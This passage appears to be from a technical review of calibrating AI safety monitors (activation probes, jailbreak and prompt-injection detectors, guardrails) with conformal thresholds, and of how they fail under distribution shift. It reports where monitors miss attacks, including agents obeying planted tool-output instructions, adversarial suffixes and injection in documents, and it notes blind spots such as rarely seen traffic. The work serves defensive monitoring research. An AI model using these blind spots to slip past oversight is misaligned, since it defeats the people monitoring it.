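The certificate already allows for an unlucky calibration set, so the test mainly checks whether new traffic resembles the calibration data. Small tests can only reveal large differences. If none of 75 harmless units sets off the alarm, the 95% confidence interval for the true false-alarm rate still extends to 4.8%.

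### Gao's four monitors

Gao's results show why a good probe may not make a good alarm. Researchers usually summarise a probe by its AUROC, the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator could use in practice.

The table gives results for probes that used only activations, with thresholds certified at 95% confidence. "Harmless" here means the event the probe predicts did not happen.

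| Benchmark and predicted event | Harmless calibration units | AUROC | False alarms at 5% / 10% budget | Detection at 5% / 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure: the input is high-stakes | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0% / 2.0% | 50.0% / 64.6% |
| LASR: the model will refuse | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8% / 8.7% | 71.9% / 77.8% |
| AgentDojo: the agent will obey a planted instruction | 100 | 0.803 | 0% / 18.7% | 5.3% / 52.6% |
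| ST-WebAgentBench: the agent's task will fail | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

Before looking at these operating points, Gao set a minimum detection rate of 80% at both budgets. No monitor reached it. Gao attributes the failures to three separate problems.

**Identifying a threshold.** ST-WebAgentBench tests agents that operate a web browser. Its test set contained 2,237 scored moments, each just before an action, but the proper unit was the task template, and only 23 harmless templates were available for calibration. A 10% false-alarm budget requires at least 29, and a 5% budget requires 59, so the monitor abstained. Reporting "zero false alarms" would have been true but uninformative, because an infinite threshold never raises an alarm.

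On the first two benchmarks the thresholds were valid, but too many harmful cases scored below them. More calibration data can only partly fix this. For LASR, an uncertified threshold aimed at 5% raised detection only from 71.9% to 74.8%, so most of the misses came from overlapping scores. The activations were still useful on Models Under Pressure, where adding the probe to a text-only monitor raised detection of high-stakes inputs from 37.8% to 64.2% at the 5% budget.

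A higher AUROC does not necessarily improve detection at the chosen false-alarm budget. When Gao retrained the LASR monitor to concentrate on false-alarm rates below 10%, AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% budget rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. This result was exploratory, and a similar attempt for the 5% budget lowered detection to 57.4%. A second AgentDojo probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts, but at the 5% budget it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

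In AgentDojo, an attacker plants an instruction in the output of one of the agent's tools. The probe reads the agent's activations between that output and the agent's next action. For a 10% false-alarm budget, the threshold was the fifth highest of 100 harmless scores, with a certified false-alarm rate of 8.92%. At this threshold, the probe flagged 14 of the 75 harmless cases in the test set, or 18.67%.

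Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, such a threshold would flag about four of 75 cases on average. Gao calculates a 0.17% probability of flagging 14 or more, allowing for chance in both the calibration and test sets. The code and threshold were unchanged, but the test used different user tasks. The certificate was correct for the population from which the calibration cases were drawn, but the test cases evidently came from a different one.

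The size of the failure also depends on the unit, which for Gao was a security case that the agent attempted ten times, as it might in a system that retries tasks. A monitor combining activations and text had a false-alarm rate of 20% with ten attempts, but between 10.6% and 11.8% when Gao recalibrated for one, three or five. With a single attempt, its detection rate at the 10% budget ranged from 0% to 96%, depending on which of the ten attempts was used. These later analyses rest on few cases, but they are reason enough not to apply a threshold calibrated on one unit to another.

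Gao's AgentDojo test shows that a correctly certified threshold can produce about twice the certified number of false alarms on new tasks. The test covered one model and one type of attack, and it had 38 harmful cases, fewer than the 40 the plan required, so it cannot show how often activation alarms fail in general.

### From curated prompts to real users

Developers often calibrate on public collections of well-written prompts because real traffic is private or unlabelled. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects detectors of jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. They set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied those thresholds to 500 harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat.

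Four of the detectors look inside the model. MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of harmless and harmful reference prompts. GradSafe does something similar with gradients, which measure how the model's output responds to changes in its weights. HiddenDetect looks for activations related to refusal, and the fourth detector is an ordinary linear probe. The fifth is a text-based baseline that measures perplexity, or how improbable the wording is. These were the false-alarm rates on ToxicChat:

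| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Only one of the 20 rates is within the budget. With 200 calibration prompts and no Beta bound, chance could explain rates up to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 are higher. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 rates exceed 5%.

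The type of calibration prompt matters more than the number. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on equally small samples from ToxicChat, its false-alarm rate was lower than with the Dolly threshold. Thresholds also carried over better between the two sets of real conversations than from Dolly to either, though not exactly. For MTK and the linear probe, this is partly because the harmless examples used to build the detector included other Dolly prompts. New Dolly prompts therefore score as unusually harmless, which sets the threshold too low. Removing exact duplicates doesn't solve this, so the calibration set should come from a different source than the probe's training data, preferably from deployment.

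Recalibrating on ToxicChat lowered MTK's false-alarm rates to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it also lowered detection. On Llama-2, MTK's average detection rate over 12 families of attacks fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The linear probe's detection rates on the four models fell from 95.4% to 70.5%, 88.0% to 68.3%, 76.5% to 50.6% and 76.5% to 40.3%. Much of the detection at the original threshold, which was nominally set for 5% false alarms, had depended on an actual false-alarm rate several times higher.

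Averages also hide large differences between attacks. SAA attacks add an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA but detected only 0.2% of these prompts at the recalibrated threshold. On Llama-2, it detected 11.4% of them at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. When so many attacks score just below the threshold, a small shift in the threshold from ordinary statistical variation can determine whether the monitor catches all of them or almost none.

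Adding known attacks to the detector's reference prompts can help, but it also changes the scores for other attacks. With SAA-like examples among the references, MTK detected every SAA prompt on Llama-3, but average detection of the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA itself and reduced average detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. A developer who updates a detector this way has to recalibrate it and measure detection again for every family.

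At a 1% budget, which is closer to what a large service needs, no internal detector caught an average of more than 41.6% of attacks on any of the four models. An alarm's usefulness also depends on how common attacks are.

A monitor that reads only text can fail in the same way. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail that compares texts for similarity. None of 192 harmless calibration replies exceeded its threshold for either of two models. If those replies had been independent samples of later traffic, the true false-alarm rate would have been below 1.6% with 95% confidence. On legitimate tasks with new templates and source formats, the guardrail flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. For the first model, the stricter threshold set by calibration also reduced the number of real problems detected from 11 of 19 to one.

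### Do stricter rules survive a shift?

Since a certified threshold leaves some of the budget unused, it might tolerate a moderate shift. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* allows a comparison. It uses a probe on the activations of a robot's control model to predict failures before they occur. The unit is an episode, or one attempt at a task. Each calibration set contained 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures.

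The study compared three ways of setting the threshold. Max-conformal applies split conformal prediction to each successful episode's highest score. Functional conformal lets the threshold vary during an episode. Learn-then-test here uses exact binomial tests to search for a threshold that meets two targets at once with 90% confidence: a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum early-detection rate.

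The search requires more data because the study starts it from 40 different thresholds and divides the 10% risk of error equally among them, leaving 0.25% for each. By the formula above, a 10% false-alarm target then requires at least 57 successful episodes instead of 22. At that target, learn-then-test could not certify even a 10% early-detection rate in seven of the 14 runs. At higher targets, it abstained in four to seven runs.

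On new episodes of familiar tasks, learn-then-test met its false-alarm target in every run where it certified a threshold, while max-conformal met it in 57% to 71% of runs. The simpler methods, including max-conformal, guarantee only that the false-alarm rate meets the target on average over calibration sets. Max-conformal's average was 19.2% for a 20% target, which is within that guarantee. The study's description of these methods as giving "a false sense of safety" is therefore partly a misreading of what they guarantee.

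None of these guarantees covers unfamiliar tasks. There, learn-then-test met its false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of certified runs. The abstract puts the simpler methods at no more than 21%, although the full results include 29% for functional conformal at the 15% target. At the 10% target, where learn-then-test certified nothing, max-conformal succeeded in 50% of runs. The average rates help to explain the difference:

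| Method and false-alarm target | Runs with a threshold | False alarms, familiar → unfamiliar tasks | Early detection, familiar → unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn-then-test, 20% | 7 of 14 | 10.4% → 15.5% | 58.1% → 37.0% |
| Max-conformal, 20% | 14 of 14 | 19.2% → 37.2% | 72.9% → 61.8% |
| Functional conformal, 20% | 14 of 14 | 18.0% → 30.7% | 54.4% → 47.0% |
| Learn-then-test, 30% | 7 of 14 | 15.2% → 24.5% | 68.2% → 50.6% |
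| Max-conformal, 15% | 14 of 14 | 14.2% → 25.8% | 64.8% → 50.7% |

False alarms increased under every method. Learn-then-test stayed within its target more often because its false-alarm rate started well below the target. This is clearest in the last two rows, where learn-then-test with a 30% target performed almost exactly like max-conformal with a 15% target. It was using a higher threshold than its target suggests. Its averages also leave out the runs in which it abstained, which may have been the difficult ones.

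A safety margin of this kind can be worthwhile, but its size reflects sampling error in the calibration set, not the size of the shift. More calibration data would shrink the margin and make the certified threshold more vulnerable to the same change in tasks.

### A misplaced threshold or a lost signal

When an alarm fails its test on new traffic, the developer can fix it by moving the threshold if the scores still separate harmful cases from harmless ones. If they don't, the monitor itself needs to change.

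*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) provides an example of each. It studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will process. Biswas set each detector's threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts, then applied that threshold to documents, some of which contained a hidden instruction that hijacked the model's task. One detector was a language model asked to judge whether the text contained an injection. Another, ProtectAI, was a smaller text classifier.

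| Detector | AUROC, prompts → documents | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.960 → 0.909 | 31.2% → 80.5% | 1.0% → 0.1% |
| ProtectAI | 0.882 → 0.424 | 54.8% → 69.3% | 1.0% → 39.7% |

The language model misses more attacks in documents, but its scores still rank most attacks above harmless documents. Its false-alarm rate is also only a tenth of the allowed rate, so a lower threshold would catch more attacks. ProtectAI's AUROC is below 0.5, which means that documents with attacks tend to score lower than those without, so no threshold makes it a useful alarm for these documents. Further tests by Biswas suggest that this happens because ProtectAI's score responds to the harmless text around an instruction. The same instruction scored 0.007 inside 600 characters of coherent, harmless text, but 0.600 inside meaningless padding of the same length.

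An AUROC of 0.909 does not determine how many attacks the judge would catch at a 1% false-alarm rate, so Biswas may be too optimistic in calling the judge's failure purely one of calibration. MTK had an even higher AUROC for SAA, yet it missed nearly all of those attacks on Llama-3 even with a recalibrated threshold. A better check is to set a new threshold on harmless cases from deployment and measure the detection rate at that threshold separately for each kind of attack.

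If the threshold can be moved, it should be recalibrated on data that matches the traffic it will face. *SpecGuard* (2026) detects backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, by measuring how often the model accepts words proposed by a draft model. Acceptance is normally higher in structured tasks than in open-ended summarisation, so the right threshold differs between them. The signal worked in all four domains tested, with an AUROC of 0.874 in the hardest, and the study recommends recalibrating on representative traffic instead of training a new detector for each domain. If the developer knows exactly how the mix of inputs has changed, reweighting the old calibration data may be enough.

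A probe can also stop working because the model has changed, even though the information it detects is still there. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two language models, updated the models and applied the old probes to the new activations. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of comparisons after quantization, but in 43% after fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and probes for refusal were the least.

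However, quantization may still make a calibrated alarm unreliable. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if an update raises every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same while false alarms increase. This is consistent with the earlier finding that quantization can make a conformal test unreliable.

Duan trained new probes on the fine-tuned models' activations and recovered most of the lost performance, so the models still represented the relevant distinction, but in a somewhat different direction. Moving the old probe's threshold would not help, because that probe still ranks cases along the old direction. In a targeted test, realigning the activations repaired all 111 probes that needed it and required no new labels.

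Any such repair changes the scores, so the developer has to calibrate again. If the probe classifies only the input and the traffic hasn't changed, the developer can reuse the old harmless calibration prompts by running them through the updated model and setting the threshold from their new scores. If the probe predicts what the model will do, the old outcomes may no longer be correct, so the developer has to rerun the tasks with the updated model.

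## Reweighting the calibration data when the shift is known

A developer who knows how the mix of inputs has changed since calibration can still use the old calibration data to set a valid threshold. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced weighted conformal prediction, which weights each calibration case by how much more or less common inputs like it have become.

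### A change in the mix of traffic

Suppose a company calibrates an alarm on 1,000 harmless cases: 900 chats and 100 transcripts of AI agents at work. It wants 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. The binomial rule for certified thresholds sets the threshold at the 39th highest score, which leaves 38 cases above it. If 18 of these are chats and 20 are transcripts, the alarm fires on 2% of the chats, 20% of the transcripts and 3.8% of all cases.

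Customers start using agents more, until harmless traffic is half chats and half transcripts. Even if the chats and transcripts themselves look the same as before, the false-alarm rate rises to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%.

The density ratio is 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 for a chat and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a transcript. Weighted conformal prediction uses these ratios as follows:

1. Give each calibration case a weight equal to the density ratio at its input.
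2. Give the new case its own weight in the same way, and treat its score as infinite.
3. Divide every weight by the total, so that the weights sum to one.
4. Set the threshold at the lowest calibration score t such that the cases scoring t or less carry at least 1−α of the weight. If there is no such score, the threshold is infinite.

With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal threshold. In the example, the calibration weights add up to 1,000, and the cases above the old threshold account for 18 × 0.556 + 20 × 5 = 110 of that, the same 11% as before, so the threshold has to rise. Suppose only eight chats and eight transcripts score above a higher threshold. For a new transcript, whose own weight of 5 is also counted, the weight above the threshold is 8 × 0.556 + 8 × 5 + 5 = 49.4 out of 1,005, or 4.9%. A ninth transcript above the threshold would raise the share above 5%.

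The new threshold meets the budget on average over the new mix, but it still flags 8% of the transcripts and only 0.9% of the chats. The company could instead calibrate chats and transcripts separately. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that coverage within each group implies coverage under any mix of the groups, so the company would not need to know the mix. Its 100 transcripts are enough to do this. Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, recommend weighting when there are many groups and some are too small to calibrate alone.

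### Why the weights restore coverage

The ordinary proof relies on the new score being equally likely to have any of the n+1 ranks. This is no longer true after a shift, but the correct probabilities are easy to find.

Suppose we have one chat and one transcript, one from calibration and the other from deployment. The chance that the chat came from calibration and the transcript from deployment is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The transcript therefore came from deployment with probability 0.45/0.50 = 90%. Normalizing the weights gives the same result, 5/(5 + 0.556) = 90%.

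The same calculation works for n+1 cases. Given the whole collection, but not which case is new, the probability that case i is the new one equals its normalised weight. Step 4 sets the threshold so that the cases with scores at or below it carry at least 1−α of the weight. The new score is therefore at or below the threshold with probability at least 1−α.

The calculation uses only the inputs, so it depends on the assumption of covariate shift, which is that the probability of an outcome given the input is the same in calibration and deployment. Under this assumption, the outcome probabilities appear in every possible arrangement and cancel. Otherwise, the weights are wrong even when the density ratio is exactly right.

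Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They created a shift by resampling the test cases with known probabilities, so they knew the true density ratio. With a 90% target, average coverage over 5,000 random splits of the data was 82.2% without weights and 90.8% with them.

### When the outcomes shift instead

In label shift, the mix of outcomes changes, but the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. During a flu epidemic, for example, more patients have flu, but patients with flu have the same symptoms as before. Weights based on symptoms alone would be wrong, because a cough is now more likely to mean flu.

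The correct weight is the ratio of the outcome's frequency in deployment to its frequency in calibration. If flu becomes twice as common, each flu case gets a weight of two. The new case's outcome is unknown, so for each possible outcome, the method computes a threshold with the weight for that outcome and includes the outcome if its score is within the threshold.

An alarm calibrated only on harmless cases needs no correction for label shift. If harmful requests become more common but harmless ones look the same, the false-alarm rate stays the same, but the share of alarms that are false changes.

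### The smaller effective sample

Weighting makes a calibration set behave like a smaller one, because a few heavily weighted cases largely determine the threshold. A common estimate of the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the company, this is 1,000² / (900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5²) = 360, so weighting has reduced its effective sample size by almost two-thirds.

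Weighting preserves the average guarantee, but coverage varies more from one calibration set to another. Tibshirani and colleagues saw this in their wing data, where an unweighted method restricted to the effective number of cases showed nearly the same spread. In *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, Pournaderi and Xiang (2024) found heavier tails on four other datasets. A developer who calibrates once is therefore more likely to draw a calibration set that gives low coverage than they would be without weighting.

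The figure of 360 can also be too high. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, shows that the relevant weights for a 5% error rate are those of the cases beyond the threshold. In the worst case, these all come from the 5% of deployment cases with the highest density ratios. The company's average ratio there is 5, so its 1,000 cases may count as only 1,000/5 = 200.

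The same analysis is more favourable when a large ratio affects few inputs. In Pournaderi's example, a subgroup grows from 0.05% of cases to 1%, with a density ratio of about 21. Under older bounds, 1,000 calibration cases would count as only 48. But the subgroup makes up a fifth of the worst 5% of deployment cases, where the ratio averages 5.2, so the 1,000 cases count as about 190.

Pournaderi describes a method by Park and colleagues that gets a certified threshold by discarding some of the data. It keeps each calibration case with a probability proportional to its density ratio. The company would keep every transcript, and would keep each chat with probability one in nine, leaving about 100 of each. This smaller set has the same mix as deployment, so the ordinary binomial rule applies. With 200 cases, it selects the fifth highest score. A drawback is that two analysts with the same data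 will discard different chats and get different thresholds. Pournaderi's own method avoids this by keeping every case with its weight. Which method gives the tighter threshold depends on the shift.

### Inputs that calibration barely contains

The threshold becomes infinite when the new case's share of the total weight exceeds α, because the calibration scores then hold less than 1−α of the weight. If the calibration weights add up to 1,000 and α is 5%, this happens when the new case's density ratio exceeds about 53.

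Suppose the company also starts running teams of agents, and their logs go from 0.1% of harmless traffic to 10%. Their density ratio is 100, so a new log from a team carries about 100/1,100 = 9% of the weight, and its threshold is infinite. The alarm would never go off on the traffic least represented in the calibration data. A developer who uses weighted thresholds should send logs with an infinite threshold to some other check.

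No weight can represent a group of inputs that never appeared in the calibration data. Bhattacharyya and Barber treat all scores from such a group as infinite. If the group makes up less than a fraction α of deployment inputs, the threshold can still be finite, but the method must require higher coverage across the other groups. Once the group's share exceeds α, the threshold is infinite for all inputs.

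### Estimating the density ratio

The company's ratios are simple because they depend only on two known shares. Bhattacharyya and Barber show that counting the groups in the calibration data lowers the guaranteed coverage only slightly. Their version of the method leaves out the new case's weight. To bound the loss in coverage, they divide each group's deployment share by its number of calibration cases and take the largest result. For the company, the bound is 0.5/100, or half a percentage point. Estimating the deployment shares from 1,000 unlabelled cases would lower the guaranteed coverage by about another tenth of a percentage point.

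Without such groups, the usual approach is to train a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier gives an input a 90% probability of coming from deployment, its odds are nine to one. These odds can be used as weights because they are proportional to the density ratio, and the constant cancels when the weights are normalised. This requires inputs from deployment but not their outcomes. On the wing data, which has only five input variables, it gave average coverage of 91.0%. Even with so few variables, one type of classifier sometimes gave a probability of exactly one, which implies an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues restricted its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

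Errors in the ratio reduce coverage. Bhattacharyya and Barber quote Lei and Candès's upper bound on the loss, which is half the average absolute error of the weights over the calibration distribution. This bound can be very pessimistic. If the company assumes that 30% of its traffic is transcripts when the true share is 50%, the bound allows 20 extra percentage points of false alarms. But a threshold with an actual false alarm rate of 5% on the assumed mix has a rate of at most 5% × 0.5/0.3 = 8.3% on the true mix.

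The Lei–Candès bound also assumes the developer estimates the ratio on data separate from the calibration set. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) notes that in practice the data used for the estimate almost always include the calibration inputs. This overlap makes the weights and scores dependent, although it reduces the variance for some simple models of the ratio.

A more serious problem is that the ratio can be enormous even when the shift is small. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) gives an example in which a small share of deployment cases falls in a tiny region of the input space. If there are ten input variables and 1% of cases fall in a region one-tenth as wide as the full range in each direction, the density ratio there is about 100 million, and no realistic calibration set would contain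 a case from that region.

Their remedy is to cap the ratio while estimating it, then aim for higher coverage to make up for the missing weight. The true ratio always averages one over calibration inputs, so one minus the average capped ratio gives the missing weight. In the example, a cap of two removes less than 1% of the weight, so aiming for 96% coverage instead of 95% is enough, apart from estimation error. For the company, however, a cap of three would remove 20% of the weight, so the same correction would require an impossible target of 115%. A target of 96.25% would actually be enough, because the capped weights represent a mix of 62.5% chats and 37.5% transcripts, and the true false-alarm rate can be at most 0.5/0.375 = 1.33 times the rate on that mix. The general correction works best when the heavily weighted inputs are a small part of deployment.

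### Weighting on inputs, activations or a summary

Estimating a density ratio over long prompts, or over activations with thousands of dimensions, is much harder than over five variables. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a way around this when the shift affects only a low-dimensional summary of the input and inputs with the same summary are distributed as before. The ratio for the summary is then the correct weight. Whether an input is a chat or a transcript is one such summary, but it works only if chats in deployment are distributed like chats in the calibration data, and likewise for transcripts.

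Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, estimated the density ratio from a general-purpose summary of each question, a 384-number embedding that places texts with similar meanings close together. They also replaced the new case's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, so that unfamiliar questions would not automatically get an infinite threshold. They calibrated 16 language models on multiple-choice questions from one subject and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Ordinary conformal prediction had median coverage below the 90% target for several models. Weighting raised the median for every model but made the prediction sets moderately larger.

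This is an improvement, but it does not guarantee 90% coverage. The theorem by Lin and colleagues subtracts a term for how much the score distribution of the weighted calibration questions differs from that of the new question, and computing that term requires answers from deployment.

Calibration data for interpretability outputs can be weighted on activations, which the probe or concept model reads directly, if the covariate-shift assumption holds: the relation between activations and the concept must be the same in deployment as in calibration. For example, if 90% of the calibration images that produce a pattern of activations have the concept "stripes", then 90% of the deployment images that produce it must too. A change in which images arrive may leave this relation intact, but fine-tuning the model can break it, because the same pattern may come to represent something else. Duan, for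 example, found that fine-tuned models represent the same distinction in a different direction. Weighting the old activations cannot correct such a change, however accurate the ratio is.

A false-alarm guarantee requires less, because every case it covers is harmless and a fixed probe always gives the same activations the same score. The correct ratio for harmless activations would therefore be enough. But unlabelled traffic also contains harmful requests. If attacks increase, the estimated ratio will be higher for harmless calibration cases that resemble attacks. Those cases tend to have high scores, so the threshold will rise and the alarm will miss more of the attacks. A developer should estimate the ratio from traffic known to be harmless, or almost entirely harmless.

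### Collapsed weights in safety classifiers

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) shows how density-ratio estimation can fail without any visible error. The study used four classifiers that label prompts as harmful or harmless: two small text classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two language models, Llama Guard 3 (eight billion parameters) and ShieldGemma (nine billion). For each one, Leong trained a logistic regression model on its internal embeddings to distinguish 300 calibration prompts from new prompts, and restricted the resulting weights to between 0.1 and 10.

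The table gives the change in coverage due to weighting, in percentage points, with the effective sample size in brackets. The target coverage was 90%. "Temporal" refers to jailbreak prompts from public collections, although they were not in date order.

| Classifier | Temporal | Paraphrased prompts | Adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +16.0 (88) | +39.0 (46) | +2.0 (206) |
| Text-Moderation | +2.0 (300) | +0.5 (300) | 0.0 (300) |
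| Llama Guard 3 | +2.0 (300) | +1.5 (300) | +10.0 (300) |
| ShieldGemma | +7.5 (300) | +0.5 (300) | +6.0 (300) |

Here, an effective sample of 300 out of 300 means that the method failed. With between 768 and 4,096 numbers per prompt and only a few hundred prompts, the linear classifier separated the two groups completely. It gave every calibration prompt a probability near zero of coming from deployment, so every weight fell to the minimum of 0.1 and the calibration prompts were all weighted equally, as they would have been without the method. The small gains in the lower three rows are at least partly an artefact, because Leong fixed the new case's weight at 1.0, ten times that of each calibration case, and this alone raises the threshold.

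Checking the average weight would have revealed the problem, since it was 0.1 when it should be close to one. By Wang and Goel's measure, roughly 90% of the weight was missing.

Leong then reduced the embeddings to 32 dimensions before estimating the ratio, using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most. On the temporal shift, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again with 64 dimensions, and both models' weights did with 128. Leong did not measure coverage after this reduction on the other two shifts.

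These gains do not show that weighting restored a useful guarantee. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones were harmful. This is not a covariate shift, and weights for a label shift could not correct it either, because computing the weight for "harmful" would require dividing by zero. Leong also didn't measure the size of the prediction sets. There are only two labels, so a set that contains both always includes the correct one, and the extra coverage may have come entirely from such sets.

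The diagnosis of the collapse is more convincing than the repair. In one test, Leong randomly split Text-Moderation's harmless prompts into two groups, so there was no shift between them. The linear classifier still separated the groups with 94% accuracy on the prompts used to train it, but its AUROC on held-out prompts was 0.53, close to chance. Its weights still cut the effective sample size from 300 to 147.

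A developer can use the same test, training a classifier to separate calibration data from deployment data. If the classifier succeeds only on its own training data, it has overfitted, and using fewer dimensions may help. If it also separates them almost perfectly on held-out data, the two populations barely overlap, and the calibration set provides little information about deployment. Reducing the dimensions can hide this difference without removing it, and the result will be valid only if the discarded directions have no effect on the score.

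### What the developer has to know

In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica Hullman objects to papers that present conformal methods as robust to shift without mentioning the methods' assumptions. She writes that there is no "knowledge-free" way around violations of the usual assumptions. Even the least demanding method she knows of requires the user to choose in advance a class of shifts to protect against.

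With weighted conformal prediction, the company's guarantee depends on two facts that its 1,000 calibration cases can't establish: that half of its harmless traffic now consists of transcripts, and that transcripts and chats otherwise look as they did before. The company can establish the first by counting, and can partly check the second by applying the old threshold to new traffic. If harmful requests are rare, the alarm should still fire on about 2% of chats and 20% of transcripts. If it fires on 35% of transcripts, either the transcripts have changed or many more of them are harmful, and a weight of five doesn't correct for either problem.

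A shift does not always reduce coverage. One reader, replying to Hullman, reported that his prediction intervals for health-insurance claims had kept good coverage through the Covid pandemic, which he had expected to disrupt them. He learned this from the outcomes rather than from a guarantee. Coverage can survive such a shift because it depends on the distribution of the scores, which a large change in the inputs may barely affect.

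The failure of Gao's AgentDojo alarm on new user tasks shows the limits of reweighting. A density ratio based on the task would have been infinite. Weights based on something coarser, such as the type of tool the agent used, would have been finite, but they would have restored the guarantee only if old and new tasks with the same type of tool produced similar scores. The calibration data could not have shown whether they did.

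## Allowing for a shift when only its size is bounded

Reweighting requires the developer to know which inputs have become more common. Without that knowledge, a developer may still be able to argue that deployment differs from calibration by at most a certain amount, called the radius. Robust conformal methods set a threshold that keeps the error rate at or below the promised level under every shift within the radius.

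### The basic bound

Fix a threshold t, and let d be the total variation distance between the distributions of scores in calibration and in deployment. The probability of any event, including "the score is at most t", differs between the two by at most d. Therefore:

P(score ≤ t in deployment) ≥ P(score ≤ t in calibration) − d

If an alarm flags 5% of harmless cases in calibration and d is 0.03, it flags at most 8% in deployment.

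A conformal threshold depends on the calibration set, but the inequality holds for every possible threshold. Averaging over calibration sets therefore gives coverage of at least 1−α−d, provided the new case is independent of the calibration cases. Correia and Louizos (2025) derive this form of the bound in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general result, in which each calibration case may have its own distribution and cases may depend on each other. For each calibration case, they measure in total variation how much the joint distribution of all the scores changes when that case swaps places with the new one. Coverage falls by at most the average of these changes. When the cases are independent and the calibration cases share one distribution, this bound can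 be almost 2d, because a swap moves two cases, so the simpler bound is tighter.

The general result is more useful when data drift gradually, because it allows older cases to get less weight. Suppose the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 with each new case, and each case gets 99% of the weight of the one after it. The loss of coverage is then at most 2 × 0.0001/(1 − 0.99), or two percentage points, but the effective sample size never exceeds about 200. On two and a half years of Australian electricity data, weights of this kind raised average coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%, against a target of 90%. These weights are fixed in advance, unlike density ratios, and they preserve the guarantee if the data are exchangeable.

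### Building the radius into the threshold

To guarantee 1−α coverage after any shift of up to ρ in total variation distance, the developer aims for 1−α+ρ coverage on the calibration distribution. The threshold is the score at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α+ρ)⌉.

With α = 0.05 and a radius of 0.04, this is the 99% quantile. It requires at least 99 calibration cases, compared with 19 with no allowance for a shift. With exactly 99, the threshold is the highest score. A radius of 0.05 would require the 100% quantile, so the threshold would be infinite and the guarantee vacuous. No finite threshold could guarantee 95% coverage in general, because a shift of that size can move 5% of cases above it.

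This guarantee is still an average over calibration sets. A developer who calibrates the threshold once can use the binomial rule to certify a false-alarm rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence from 299 harmless units. Adding the radius then gives a rate of at most 5% after the shift, with the same confidence.

The protection lowers the detection rate even if no shift occurs, because the alarm must now run at a 1% false-alarm rate. At that rate, the internal jailbreak detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested missed most attacks. The radius must also be smaller than the error budget, so a service with a 0.1% budget could only allow for a distance below 0.001.

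Actual shifts can be much larger. One of those detectors had a threshold set for 5% false alarms on curated prompts, but it flagged 23.6% of harmless prompts from real users. If its true rate on curated prompts was 5%, the two score distributions were at least 0.19 apart in total variation. If an unlucky calibration set had made that rate 9%, the distance would still be about 0.15. Any radius large enough to cover this shift would have made a 5% guarantee vacuous. The same is true of the AgentDojo alarm that Gao tested. Its false-alarm rate was 18.7% instead of an expected 5% or so, which suggests a distance of about 0.14, more than its budget of 10%.

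### Limiting the density ratio instead

Total variation allows a small share of cases to change in any way. A developer who can rule out entirely new kinds of input may prefer an f-divergence, which is the average over the calibration distribution of a convex function f of the density ratio, with f(1) = 0. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) shows that for a broad class of f-divergences, the worst-case quantile is an ordinary quantile at a higher level. That level depends only on f, the radius and α, and can be found with a short numerical search.

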